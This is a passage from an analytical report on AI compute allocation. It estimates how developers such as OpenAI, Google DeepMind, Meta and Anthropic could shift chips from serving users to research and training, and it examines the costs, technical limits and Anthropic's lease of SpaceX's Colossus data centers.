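A serving fleet of 870,000 H100e could run more than a million automated researchers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) Nvidia's newest racks could write if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a freely available model with a trillion parameters. The racks sold by the end of 2025 held about 40% of the world's AI compute, or some 8 million H100e. With 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 tokens of output, a pattern typical of AI agents, they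 could write about 500 million tokens a second. The serving fleet is about a tenth that size, so it could write about 50 million tokens a second, enough for 1.4 million agents each writing 35 tokens a second.

The true number for OpenAI could be several times lower, because its fleet includes older chips and its models may be larger than Kimi K2.6. But even 100,000 agents would far outnumber the human researchers at any AI company, and the agents would soon need chips for their experiments.

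Reinforcement learning can use more of the fleet because only part of it requires training. The model first attempts a task by inference, writing text that researchers call a *reasoning trace* as it works through the problem. A program or another model then grades the attempts. Training is needed only for the update that follows, which makes the better kinds of attempt more likely.

In the simplest arrangement, all the chips wait for the slowest attempt to finish, update the model together and start again. *Asynchronous reinforcement learning* removes the wait. One group of chips keeps generating attempts while another trains on finished ones and periodically sends the first group a new copy of the model. But the attempts then come from a slightly outdated copy, and the model learns less from them as that copy gets older.

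The two groups can be in different data centers because they exchange little data. The traces are mostly text, and a copy of a trillion-parameter model takes about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Even a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could deliver that copy in under seven minutes.

Serving chips can also speed up training that they cannot do themselves, by taking over generation from chips that can train. Suppose a reinforcement learning job runs on 100 chips in a training cluster, with 60 generating attempts and 40 training the model. The developer adds 100 serving chips that can only generate, then moves 40 of the original 60 to training. The job now has 120 chips generating and 80 training, so it runs twice as fast.

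The same kind of swap can free chips for any other training. In Dean's forecast for 2026, synthetic data and automated researchers use 24% of a leading developer's compute, and serving customers uses 28%. If the 24% runs on chips that can also train models, the developer could move all of that work to the chips that serve customers and use the freed chips for training. Most of the customer-serving chips would then contribute to AI development, even if none of them could train a model.

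### Why peak speed misstates what a serving fleet can do

The H100e measures a chip's arithmetic speed, but memory speed often matters more when a model writes text. Inference has two stages. In the first, *prefill*, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. This takes a lot of arithmetic, so the speed of the chip's processors limits how fast this stage runs. In the second, *decoding*, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every token. Its processors are idle much of the time until the data arrives.

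Epoch AI works this out for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a *rack-scale system* in which fast links join 72 chips so that they can work almost as one. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second between memory and processors, so reading the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 takes about 0.87 milliseconds. One reading can serve many users, because the rack can work out the next token for all of them at once. If B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, and the rack processes new prompts while it writes answers to earlier ones, each batch takes

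time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B

The expression 1.5B is the time for arithmetic, and 869 + 0.5B is the time for moving data. The table applies the formula to batches of different sizes:

| Users at once | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | 330 |

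In 111 benchmark runs that Epoch AI compared with its model, real racks achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. Even at these speeds, a rack with few users leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused, and beyond a certain number, each additional user only slows down the others. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches that point at about 130 users instead of 870.

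Users want answers quickly, so a developer may have to keep batches small when serving them. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models the tradeoff between the speed of an answer and its cost per token. Nobody waits for an individual reasoning trace generated for research, so a diverted chip could work in larger batches and produce more text than it did for users.

Because memory matters so much, chips with similar peak speeds can differ greatly in how many users they can serve. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's *Inference Performance Index* to measure this capacity. The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier context in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. It accounts for arithmetic, memory size and speed, and the links between chips.

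The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that a GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has 8 times the inference capacity of an H200, from the older Hopper generation. The gap in peak 8-bit speed is far smaller. Epoch AI counts the closely related GB200 as about 2.5 H100 equivalents and the H200 as one. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents but only 50% of its peak compute.

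A developer that wants more training compute should therefore move its older chips from serving users to training first. Suppose it serves users with 1 million H100e of Hopper chips and 1 million H100e of Blackwell chips. Per H100e, the Blackwell chips can serve about 8 / 2.5 = 3.2 times as many agents, so they provide 76% of the serving capacity. Moving all the Hopper chips to training shifts half of the fleet's arithmetic capacity but reduces serving capacity by only 24%. Hopper chips can be used for training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

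The index is a modeled estimate that leaves out differences in software. In a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half of the predicted output. NVIDIA, which sells the GB300 racks, claims they can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, but it chose one demanding setting for the comparison. Epoch AI's factor of 8 per chip is only about 5 per megawatt. Both figures still imply that older chips should be diverted first. The advantage of newer chips will shrink as Hopper chips are retired, since Epoch AI expects the next generation to have only about 2.2 times the inference capacity of the GB300.

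### Training on chips that served users

OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, which can both train and run models. One rack is enough for many experiments. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, and a common training method needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so the rack could hold a model of several hundred billion parameters during training. At 40% utilization, it would perform about 9×10²² FLOP in a week, around 0.4% of the compute probably used to train GPT-4o. A fleet of such racks could run thousands of small experiments at once.

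Chips designed only for inference are less flexible because they can leave out features that training needs, such as more precise arithmetic, fast links to many other chips, and memory for the extra data that a model's updates require. Brockman told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI also uses other companies' chips, depending on the workload, and is developing its own. The larger the share of specialized inference chips in OpenAI's serving fleet, the more the company will have to rely on swapping jobs.

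*Pretraining*, a model's initial training on large amounts of text, is the hardest work to move. Thousands of chips have to work on the same model and keep exchanging results. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to divide the work:

| Method | What each chip handles | When chips exchange results |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the training data | Once per update of the model |
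| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the model's layers | Whenever data passes to the next group of layers |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the specialized parts ("experts") in each layer | In every layer |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each calculation within a layer | After every one or two large multiplications |

Developers combine these methods. Falcon-180B, for example, was trained on 4,096 chips using 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, like those inside a rack, while data parallelism can use slower ones because the chips exchange results only once per update. A serving fleet made of modern racks already has the fast links, so whether it can pretrain a large model depends on the network between racks and between sites.

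### Joining several data centers for one run

Chips that serve users may be spread over many sites. Google has split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a much larger case, a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber.

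In this design, every site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of data. The sites then combine their results, update the model and start on the next batch. The run uses 5×10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times as much as Grok 4, and lasts 100 days. Epoch AI assumes a model of 72 trillion parameters and batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which means about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds.

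The sites have to combine their results within about 0.25 seconds to avoid lengthening the run by more than 5%. Distance is a minor problem, since a signal takes only 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The amount of data is much harder to handle, because each connection between neighboring sites would have to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. The network would still cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centers would cost to build.

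The low cost helps less if a developer wants to divert chips quickly. Epoch AI's plan assumes that the company builds the network along with the data centers, but diverted chips have to use existing connections. Laying fiber across several states requires permits and construction, which would use up some of the time diversion is supposed to save. An ordinary 10-gigabit business connection can't replace that fiber, because in one second it could carry the updates for a model of only about 560 million parameters.

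A smaller model, with 2 trillion parameters, would need only about 170 terabits a second at the same pace of updates, slightly less than the MAREA cable can carry. Companies that already have strong private networks between their sites might manage this. Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI, plans to connect its large AI data centers for this kind of training.

Epoch AI chose pure pretraining as the hardest case. It expects much of the computing power in a real training run to go to generating synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts, which are easier to spread out.

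### The limit on a single three-month run

Adding chips to a training run eventually stops helping, even with excellent connections between sites, because each chip gets a smaller piece of the calculation. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with d rows and d columns, takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² transfers to and from memory. Halving d therefore cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the transfers only to a quarter. When the pieces are small enough, the chips spend more time moving data than calculating.

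Using a detailed model of these delays, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated that a three-month run larger than about 2×10²⁸ FLOP would use its chips inefficiently. Epoch AI reports that beyond this point a developer can still enlarge the run, but gets less and less from each added chip. At about 2×10³¹ FLOP the run becomes impossible to finish in time, however many chips the developer adds. Each update has to wait for signals to pass between chips, which gives an upper limit on the number of parameters N:

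N ≤ (t × B) / (80 × L × s)

Here t is the length of the run, B the number of tokens in a batch, L the number of layers in the model, and s the delay for each exchange between chips. The formula assumes 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. With a three-month run, 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, N is about 400 trillion.

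At 40% utilization, OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 would have performed about 1.1×10²⁸ FLOP in three months, so OpenAI could have put every chip into one run without reaching the lower limit of 2×10²⁸ FLOP. The 7 million H100e projected for the end of 2026 would perform about 4.3×10²⁸. If they were split evenly between R&D and serving, the R&D chips alone would reach the limit. Adding the serving chips would then help a single three-month run much less than doubling the chips would below the limit. The serving chips could still run experiments or generate traces, or the developer could extend the run.

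Larger batches could raise the limit. They give each chip more work between updates, but beyond a certain size, further increases add little to what the model learns. The estimate of 2×10²⁸ FLOP assumes that the useful batch size grows with the cube root of the model's size. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that it grows faster, roughly with the square root of the amount of training data, which would raise the limit to about 3×10³⁰ FLOP, or 70 times what OpenAI's projected fleet could do in three months. The 10-gigawatt plan, which exceeds the lower limit, also relies on a study that found square-root growth, and it assumes that the problem of coordinating chips within each site is solved.

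The estimate dates from 2024, and newer hardware could move the limit in either direction. Chips that calculate faster also have to exchange data faster, and the limit was lower for the H100 than for its slower predecessor, the A100. Newer racks connect 72 chips with fast links, compared with eight in a typical H100 server, which should raise the limit. The net effect depends on whether the links and memory have improved as much as the speed of arithmetic.

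### What withdrawing service costs

OpenAI earned about $2 of revenue for each dollar it spent on inference in 2024. Anthropic earned about $1.70 per dollar in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion. At these ratios, renting additional chips at up to 1.7 to 2 times the normal price is cheaper than taking them from users, if there are chips available to rent.

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's reported cloud spending in 2025 at $16.3 billion. If half of that served users, three months of serving compute cost about $2 billion. Diverting all of it to research and training for those three months would have cost OpenAI roughly $3.4 billion to $4.2 billion in revenue, by the same ratios. This estimate assumes that customers stop paying as soon as the service stops and return when it resumes, but some would switch to a competitor for good.

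Users also object to smaller cuts. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed older models and set tighter limits on use. After strong complaints, it brought the older models back within days, as The Stack reported.

Business customers are harder to cut off than casual users because OpenAI has made commitments to them and they build its models into their own products. They also account for a growing part of demand. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long tasks performed by AI agents now dominate the traffic on serving chips, and that OpenAI's enterprise agentic spending overtook ChatGPT spending in April 2026.

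Developers will probably lose more revenue over time for each chip they move from serving users to research. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a given model grows about 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain because it counts tokens from small and large models alike. If it is roughly right, token prices will rise, and so will the revenue each serving chip earns.

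Some of the chips that run a developer's models are also beyond its control. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and the chips it uses for this may add as much as 25% to OpenAI's own fleet. At the end of 2025 that would have been as many as 436,000 H100e, or a third of all the chips serving OpenAI's models. OpenAI may be unable to move these chips to research.

The arrangement also makes it more costly for OpenAI to withdraw its own service. Some of the customers it turned away could use the same models through Microsoft, which has not shared that revenue with OpenAI since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. Anthropic's models also run on cloud partners' services, which probably took about 10% of its compute in 2025. Anthropic pays for these chips and counts the revenue as its own, but it may have no more power to reassign them than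 OpenAI has over Microsoft's.

### Idle hours, free users and all users

A developer can move part of its serving compute to R&D by using the chips when demand is low, such as at night, or by no longer serving people who don't pay. The table compares these options for a developer that splits its compute evenly between R&D and users, assuming that average demand is 70% of the peak and that free users take half of the serving compute. The demand and free-user figures are illustrative, since OpenAI doesn't publish either.

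| Chips the developer takes | Gain in R&D compute | Months of build-out at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Idle hours only | 1.3x | 2.3 |
| All chips that serve free users | 1.5x | 3.5 |
| All chips that serve any user | 2x | 6.0 |

A developer can use quiet hours for research and training while losing almost no revenue, but freeing the racks takes some work. When half the users go to sleep, all the racks keep running with smaller batches until the developer moves the remaining users onto fewer racks. The freed racks suit jobs that can stop each morning, such as generating reasoning traces or synthetic data. They are a poor fit for a large pretraining run, which the developer would have to reorganize twice a day. The gain is smaller if users in other time zones keep demand steady, or if the developer already fills quiet hours with other work.

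Cutting off free users costs little revenue at first, but some would later have become paying customers. A developer could instead keep serving them with a smaller model. If that model needs a quarter as much compute for each answer, this frees three quarters of the chips that served free users and raises R&D compute by a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI expects a similar shift in the market if demand outgrows supply, as prices rise for the best models and everyday users move to cheaper ones.

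Taking the chips from all users gives the largest gain, but it ends the income that helps pay for the chips. A company might do this for a few weeks if it expected a decisive advance, or if a government ordered it to. The gain is smaller at a developer that already devotes most of its chips to research. Paying customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, so cutting them all off would have increased the compute available for other uses by at most 37%, which build-out would add in less than three months.

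## Google and Meta: chips the parent company uses for other things

OpenAI and Anthropic can only reassign chips that they already rent. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs could also get chips from their parent companies, each of which owns far more than its laboratory uses. The parent can move chips to the laboratory without signing a contract or waiting for a delivery. It only has to stop using them for something else, such as renting them out or choosing which advertisements to show.

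### How many chips the parents could hand over

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million. About three quarters were Google's own TPU chips, and the rest came from Nvidia. Some were not yet installed. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that around 4 million were operating, but its September model gives 3.42 million (2.62 to 4.55 million). DeepMind used about 1.58 million.

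If DeepMind had received every chip Google was operating, its compute would have grown by a factor of at most 2.5 using the May figure, or 2.2 using the September figure. The factor would be 3.2 for all the chips Google owned, but that includes chips in warehouses, which can't be diverted.

The number of chips is better known than how Google divides them. Epoch AI calculates DeepMind's share like this:

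DeepMind's share = C × a + (1 − C) × b

Here C is the share of Google's AI compute that goes to its cloud business, a is DeepMind's share of the cloud compute, and b is DeepMind's share of the rest. C is about 50%, according to Google's statements. The figures for a and b, 35% and 57%, are mostly guesses. Epoch AI reasons that businesses use Gemini, DeepMind's main model, less than they use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so a is fairly low. For b, it points out that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $16.76 billion of spending in 2025 under a heading that consists mostly of shared AI research.

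The resulting share is 46%, but anything from 32% to 67% is plausible, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.1. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with the cloud business taking half, because only 10% would be left for consumer use of Gemini, Search, YouTube, advertising and everything else.

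Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e (1.87 to 2.84 million), of which 1.72 million were operating (1.31 to 2.29 million). Its laboratory used about 996,000, including perhaps 91,000 that Meta rented from other companies. If the laboratory keeps the rented chips and gets every chip Meta owned, the ceiling is 2.4 times its current computing power. If it gets only the operating chips, the ceiling is 1.8 times. Epoch AI assumes that the laboratory already had 52% of Meta's operating chips, but says this is a rough estimate. Its range is 33% to 81%, which would put the ceiling for operating chips at about 3 times at the low end and 1.2 times at the high end.

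The median estimates imply the following gains. Both laboratories' compute grew about fourfold in 2025, so the last column uses that rate.

| Chips the laboratory takes | H100e, end of 2025 | Gain in the laboratory's compute | Months of build-out at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: outside cloud customers | 1.1 million | 1.7x | 5 |
| Google: advertising, recommenders and other internal uses | 0.7 million | 1.5x | 3 |
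| Google: all of these | 1.8 million | 2.2x | 7 |
| Meta: recommenders and other core business | 0.8 million | 1.8x | 5 |

DeepMind's research would gain more if Google also stopped running Gemini for users. Alphabet's spending is weak evidence that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for R&D. If so, using all of Google's operating chips would have multiplied that by 3.4, a gain of nearly 11 months. Google would have to shut down its chatbot, its AI services for businesses and much of its advertising technology at the same time to free those chips.

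### Cloud customers

Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said at an investor conference in March 2026 that half or just over half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud that year (Alphabet 2026, transcript). That share includes the chips that run Gemini for businesses, which already count as DeepMind's. The rest of Google Cloud's share, 1.1 million H100e, is mostly used for other companies' work.

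Moving these chips would be technically easy, since cloud companies reassign machines between customers all the time, but contracts stand in the way. On an earnings call in January 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that its contracts with some of its largest customers cover a GPU's entire useful life. Google doesn't publish the length of its contracts, but its backlog, the value of signed orders it has yet to fulfill, reached $514 billion in mid-2026, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows* (2026). Cloud revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026).

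Google could start by taking back chips from customers who rent by the hour or whose contracts are about to end. That would break no promises, but it would free chips only gradually. Google has also begun selling complete TPU systems, which it can't take back.

Some of Google's customers compete with DeepMind. Anthropic rents chips from Google, and in 2025 Meta reportedly agreed to pay Google $10 billion for computing power over six years. At the rental price Epoch AI assumes for Meta, that would pay for about 140,000 H100e. If Google took such chips back, it would slow a rival while helping DeepMind, and that would make other companies reluctant to rent from Google again.

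### Recommenders and advertising

Meta's recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, are large transformers, the same general type of model that ChatGPT uses. No contract obliges Meta to run them at a particular size, so it could cut their compute almost immediately. Doing so would cost it some of its advertising revenue, which exceeds $200 billion a year.

Whether that cost is worth paying depends on whether the chips bring in more revenue than renting others would cost. At the $1.34 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's 2025 contracts, renting 830,000 H100e would cost about $9.7 billion a year, or 5% of the advertising revenue. If taking the recommenders' chips cost Meta more than 5% of that revenue, renting would be better, provided Meta could find the capacity. Chips available at short notice cost more. Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $4.50 per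 H100e-hour from October 2026, and at that price the threshold is around 16%.

Turning off every recommender would almost certainly cost more than either threshold, because recommenders decide what appears in people's feeds. Keeping the current recommenders running without training new ones, or replacing them with smaller models, might cost Meta less, but the loss could still be large. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 5% rise in the time people spend on Facebook and a 30% rise for Instagram videos. Epoch AI thinks the gains from several years of scaling up recommenders could easily be worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Going back to the smaller systems of a few years ago could therefore cost Meta more than renting the chips at the 2025 price.

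Google has even more revenue at risk per chip. Its advertising brought in about $82 billion in the last quarter of 2025, including $63.1 billion from Search (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, 2026), while all its internal uses outside DeepMind ran on only about 0.7 million H100e. Both companies also need their advertising income to buy new chips. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after expenses and investments, was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Meta's had turned negative too (Martin, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, 2026). A diversion that reduced advertising revenue would leave less money for the hardware meant to end the shortage.

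### Internal tools and other products

Google also uses AI for translation, maps, its Waymo driverless cars and its employees' work. In early 2026, coding agents wrote about half of its code, and its finance department had an agent to manage the company's cash. Google could turn off an internal tool in a day without breaking a contract. But many of these tools probably run on Gemini, so their chips already count as DeepMind's, and turning the tools off would give researchers more chips without increasing DeepMind's total. Engineers, including those who build the next model, would also work more slowly without their coding agents.

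Waymo's computing power would be harder to cut because Waymo has outside investors and provides more than 400,000 rides a week. Neither Google nor Meta discloses how much computing power such smaller uses take.

### How companies have divided scarce chips

Microsoft has been the most open about its priorities. Hood said in January 2026 that the company first provides enough chips for its own Copilot products, then for research and development, and gives the rest to its cloud business, Azure. Azure's revenue had grown 39% over the year, and she said growth would have exceeded 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company did not want to maximize just one of its businesses.

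This ranking, which puts a company's own research ahead of its cloud customers, applies to new chips. Microsoft also reassigns chips that are already running. Hood said efficiency gains had let the company reallocate some capacity to Azure and earn money from it within the same quarter. By July, Microsoft was developing more of its own models and running both these and OpenAI's on its Maia 200 chips (Microsoft, 2026), so the same chips can serve a partner or a competing in-house project.

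Directing new chips to a laboratory is slower than reassigning chips already in use, but it can achieve nearly as much within a year. If Google's 3.4 million operating H100e grow 2.6-fold in a year, the company gains about 5.5 million. DeepMind would end that year with 4.1 million if it got its usual 46% of the new chips, and with 7 million, or 1.7 times as many, if it got all of them. No customer would lose a chip that it already uses, but Google would fail to deliver the additional capacity it has promised.

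Google hasn't published a ranking like Microsoft's. Ashkenazi said the company reviews its allocations very often and, because it mostly uses TPUs internally, can keep "moving that capacity to where it's needed". She also said Google Cloud had ended several quarters with more demand than it could supply. On the February earnings call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that how far Google could close the gap between supply and demand in 2026 depended on what it had done in earlier years. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Ashkenazi said in July that supply was still short.

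Google responded by renting more computing capacity. Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* (2026) reports that Google planned to use other companies' capacity until its own data centers caught up. Since Google is paying SpaceX's prices instead of taking chips from its existing businesses, it probably expects that taking those chips would cost the businesses more than the rent.

Meta has shifted further toward its laboratory. In early 2025 it said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Capital spending included buildings and other things besides AI chips, so this doesn't show that recommenders got most of the chips. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the spending was on AI, recommenders might have received as little as 30% of that portion. Later that year Meta hired leading researchers at great expense, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised them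 "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Industry analysts estimated in mid-2025 that recommenders still used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs.

Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory's compute grew from 248,000 to 996,000 H100e during 2025. Most of this growth came from new hardware, as Meta's operating chips roughly tripled while the laboratory's assumed share of them rose only from 45% to 52%. Both shares are rough assumptions, so the size of the reallocation is uncertain. From late 2025, Meta signed contracts to rent computing power from CoreWeave, Google and others, which suggests that it too would rather pay for more chips than take many from its recommendation systems.

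### Can a recommender fleet train a large model?

Meta trains its recommenders on "thousands" of GPUs. It used 16,000 H100s to train its language model Llama 3 405B and 32,000 to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. A cluster built to train recommenders could run many experiments, but it might be too small for the largest training runs. The chips that rank posts for users may be even less suitable for those runs, because separate servers can rank posts without fast links between them. These chips could still take over the laboratory's inference and free its better-connected clusters, such as the one with 100,000 H100s that Meta built in late 2024.

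About a fifth of Meta's computing power comes from AMD chips, and Epoch AI isn't sure what Meta uses them for. If all of them ran recommenders, they would make up around 40% of the recommender fleet. Programs tuned for Nvidia chips need extra work before they run well on AMD's. If the AMD chips achieved only half their usual efficiency after the move, the laboratory's compute would grow by a factor of 1.7 instead of 1.8, and the increase would be worth a little over four months instead of about five.

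Google's internal chips would be easier for DeepMind to use, since they are mostly TPUs, which DeepMind already uses to train Gemini. Chips taken from cloud customers would be more mixed. If those customers use all of Google's Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips could make up three quarters of the 1.1 million H100e that DeepMind would gain, and DeepMind would have to adapt its software to them. With good enough connections between sites, Google's whole operating fleet could have performed about 2.1×10²⁸ FLOP in three months at 40% utilization. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected a single three-month run to start using its chips inefficiently at roughly that size.

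## Renting: Anthropic's lease of the Colossus 1 data center

Anthropic has no parent company to give it more chips, so when it ran short in 2026, it rented them from a competitor. In May, it leased all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center of SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that develops the Grok models.

Anthropic ran short of computing power because its growth forecast was far too low. Tom's Hardware reports that the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much its customers will want. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei told a developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year. But in the first quarter, revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold. Customers ran into usage limits, and most of the hardware Anthropic had on order was still months or years away.

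### What Anthropic rented and on what terms

The companies signed the lease on May 3, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, a newsletter that compares company filings. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it would have more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) lists H100s, H200s and the newer GB200s. Epoch AI estimates that the whole site has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, which is consistent with the number of GPUs if roughly a quarter of them are GB200s.

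Anthropic raised its usage limits on the day of the announcement, including doubling the five-hour limit for paying users of Claude Code, its programming tool. It credited the lease "along with our other recent compute deals", so the higher limits don't prove that the chips were already working. SpaceX charged a reduced fee in May and June while it handed over the capacity, which suggests that Anthropic had all of it by about July. Moving 300,000 H100e to a new user therefore took one to two months.

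Both companies said the chips would serve Claude's paying subscribers. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, also wrote that they were for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Research may still have gained from the lease, because Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool and has software that assigns jobs to different kinds of chips. If the rented GPUs took over work from Anthropic's other chips, researchers could use the freed chips. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute between research and inference.

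SpaceX disclosed the price on May 20, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2 (SpaceX filing, quoted in Willison, 2026). The payments would total nearly $45 billion over three years, but either company could leave on 90 days' notice after an initial three months. The firm commitment therefore lasted about six months and was worth at most $7.5 billion.

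SpaceX had wanted the short term. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, explained that "we might need the compute back", as Malik (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. The companies nevertheless kept enlarging the deal. By late September its maximum value had reached $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. A month later, Anthropic's own stock-market filing gave $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, set the successive terms side by side:

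| Date | Capacity | Monthly payment | When either side can first give notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 6, 2026 | Colossus 1, over 220,000 GPUs | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| June 12, 2026 | Both sites, about 325,000 GPUs | $1.25 billion | After three months |
| October 26, 2026 | Not disclosed | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers everything, expected in December | January and March 2027, under two agreements |

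The notice period is still 90 days, so the earliest possible exits are in April and May 2027.

### How much time the lease saved

Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Colossus 1 alone adds 25% to that. At fourfold annual growth, an increase of that size takes ln 1.25 / ln 4 = 0.16 years, or about two months, of build-out.

Two months overstates the time saved, because Anthropic's fleet had grown by the time it signed the lease. At a growth rate of four times a year, 1.2 million H100e in December would have become about 1.9 million by early May. Colossus 1 added 16% to that, which saved a little over five weeks of growth. The handover took one to two months, so Anthropic received the last of the chips at about the time its ordinary growth would have added the same amount. The lease still left it with more compute than it would otherwise have had, because that growth continued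 as well.

The June terms included about 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, which could have nearly doubled the gain. If they were typical of the site, most were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At 2.5 H100e each, they would provide another 260,000 H100e, for a total of about 560,000. That is nearly half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, or more than three months of build-out. For a fleet that had doubled by the middle of 2026, it is less than two months of build-out.

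On the same assumption, $1.25 billion a month is about $3.06 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI suspected in May that Anthropic was paying a large premium, and Anthropic's earlier spending supports this. In the first quarter of 2026, before the lease, it spent $3.3 billion on compute and infrastructure, or about $1.08 per H100e-hour if its fleet was growing fourfold a year. The comparison is rough, partly because much of Anthropic's other hardware is Google and Amazon chips, which can be cheaper than Nvidia's for the same peak speed. It still suggests that Anthropic paid up to three times its usual price to quickly get chips that were already running.

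The companies haven't disclosed how many chips the enlarged deal covers. Its $3.1 billion a month would rent about 1.4 million H100e at $3.06 per H100e-hour, or about 940,000 at the $4.50 that Google pays SpaceX. If Anthropic finishes the year with nearly 5 million H100e in total, the chips rented from SpaceX will have put it two to three months ahead of where it would be without them. Only part of that gain comes from diversion, because many of the rented chips will be new.

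### What Anthropic's bills show

Anthropic's compute spending roughly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. The first two figures below come from its filing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the second-quarter amount, and subtracting that from the first-half total of $8.95 billion gives the first-quarter amount. The third-quarter figure is Epoch AI's estimate.

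About $5 billion of this probably went to the lease. SpaceX's accounts show that a single "Customer B" provided 34.5% of its $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter. The filing doesn't name the customer, but Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's compute bill | Paid to SpaceX | Everything else |
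|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.3 billion | None | $3.3 billion |
| Second | $5.6 billion | At most $2.5 billion | At least $3.1 billion |
| Third | Nearly $10 billion | About $5 billion | About $5 billion |

About 75% of the increase in spending from the first quarter to the third therefore went to SpaceX. Spending on everything else grew by around half in the same six months. The split is approximate because the two companies may count the same payment in different quarters.

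Only part of the $5 billion paid for existing capacity. Three months at the June rate cost $3.75 billion, and the remaining $1.3 billion or so probably paid for chips that SpaceX added later. Colossus 1 was existing capacity, since it had been running for well over a year. It is less clear whether the first chips that Anthropic rented at Colossus 2 were, because that site was still growing. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites together had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, close to what Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs would provide. SpaceXAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 in May, so it must have installed more chips there after the end of 2025, and Anthropic may have received some of them.

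At most, then, a little under 40% of Anthropic's third-quarter bill paid for running chips that it took over from SpaceXAI. Chips from its other suppliers are mostly new, and they arrive much more slowly:

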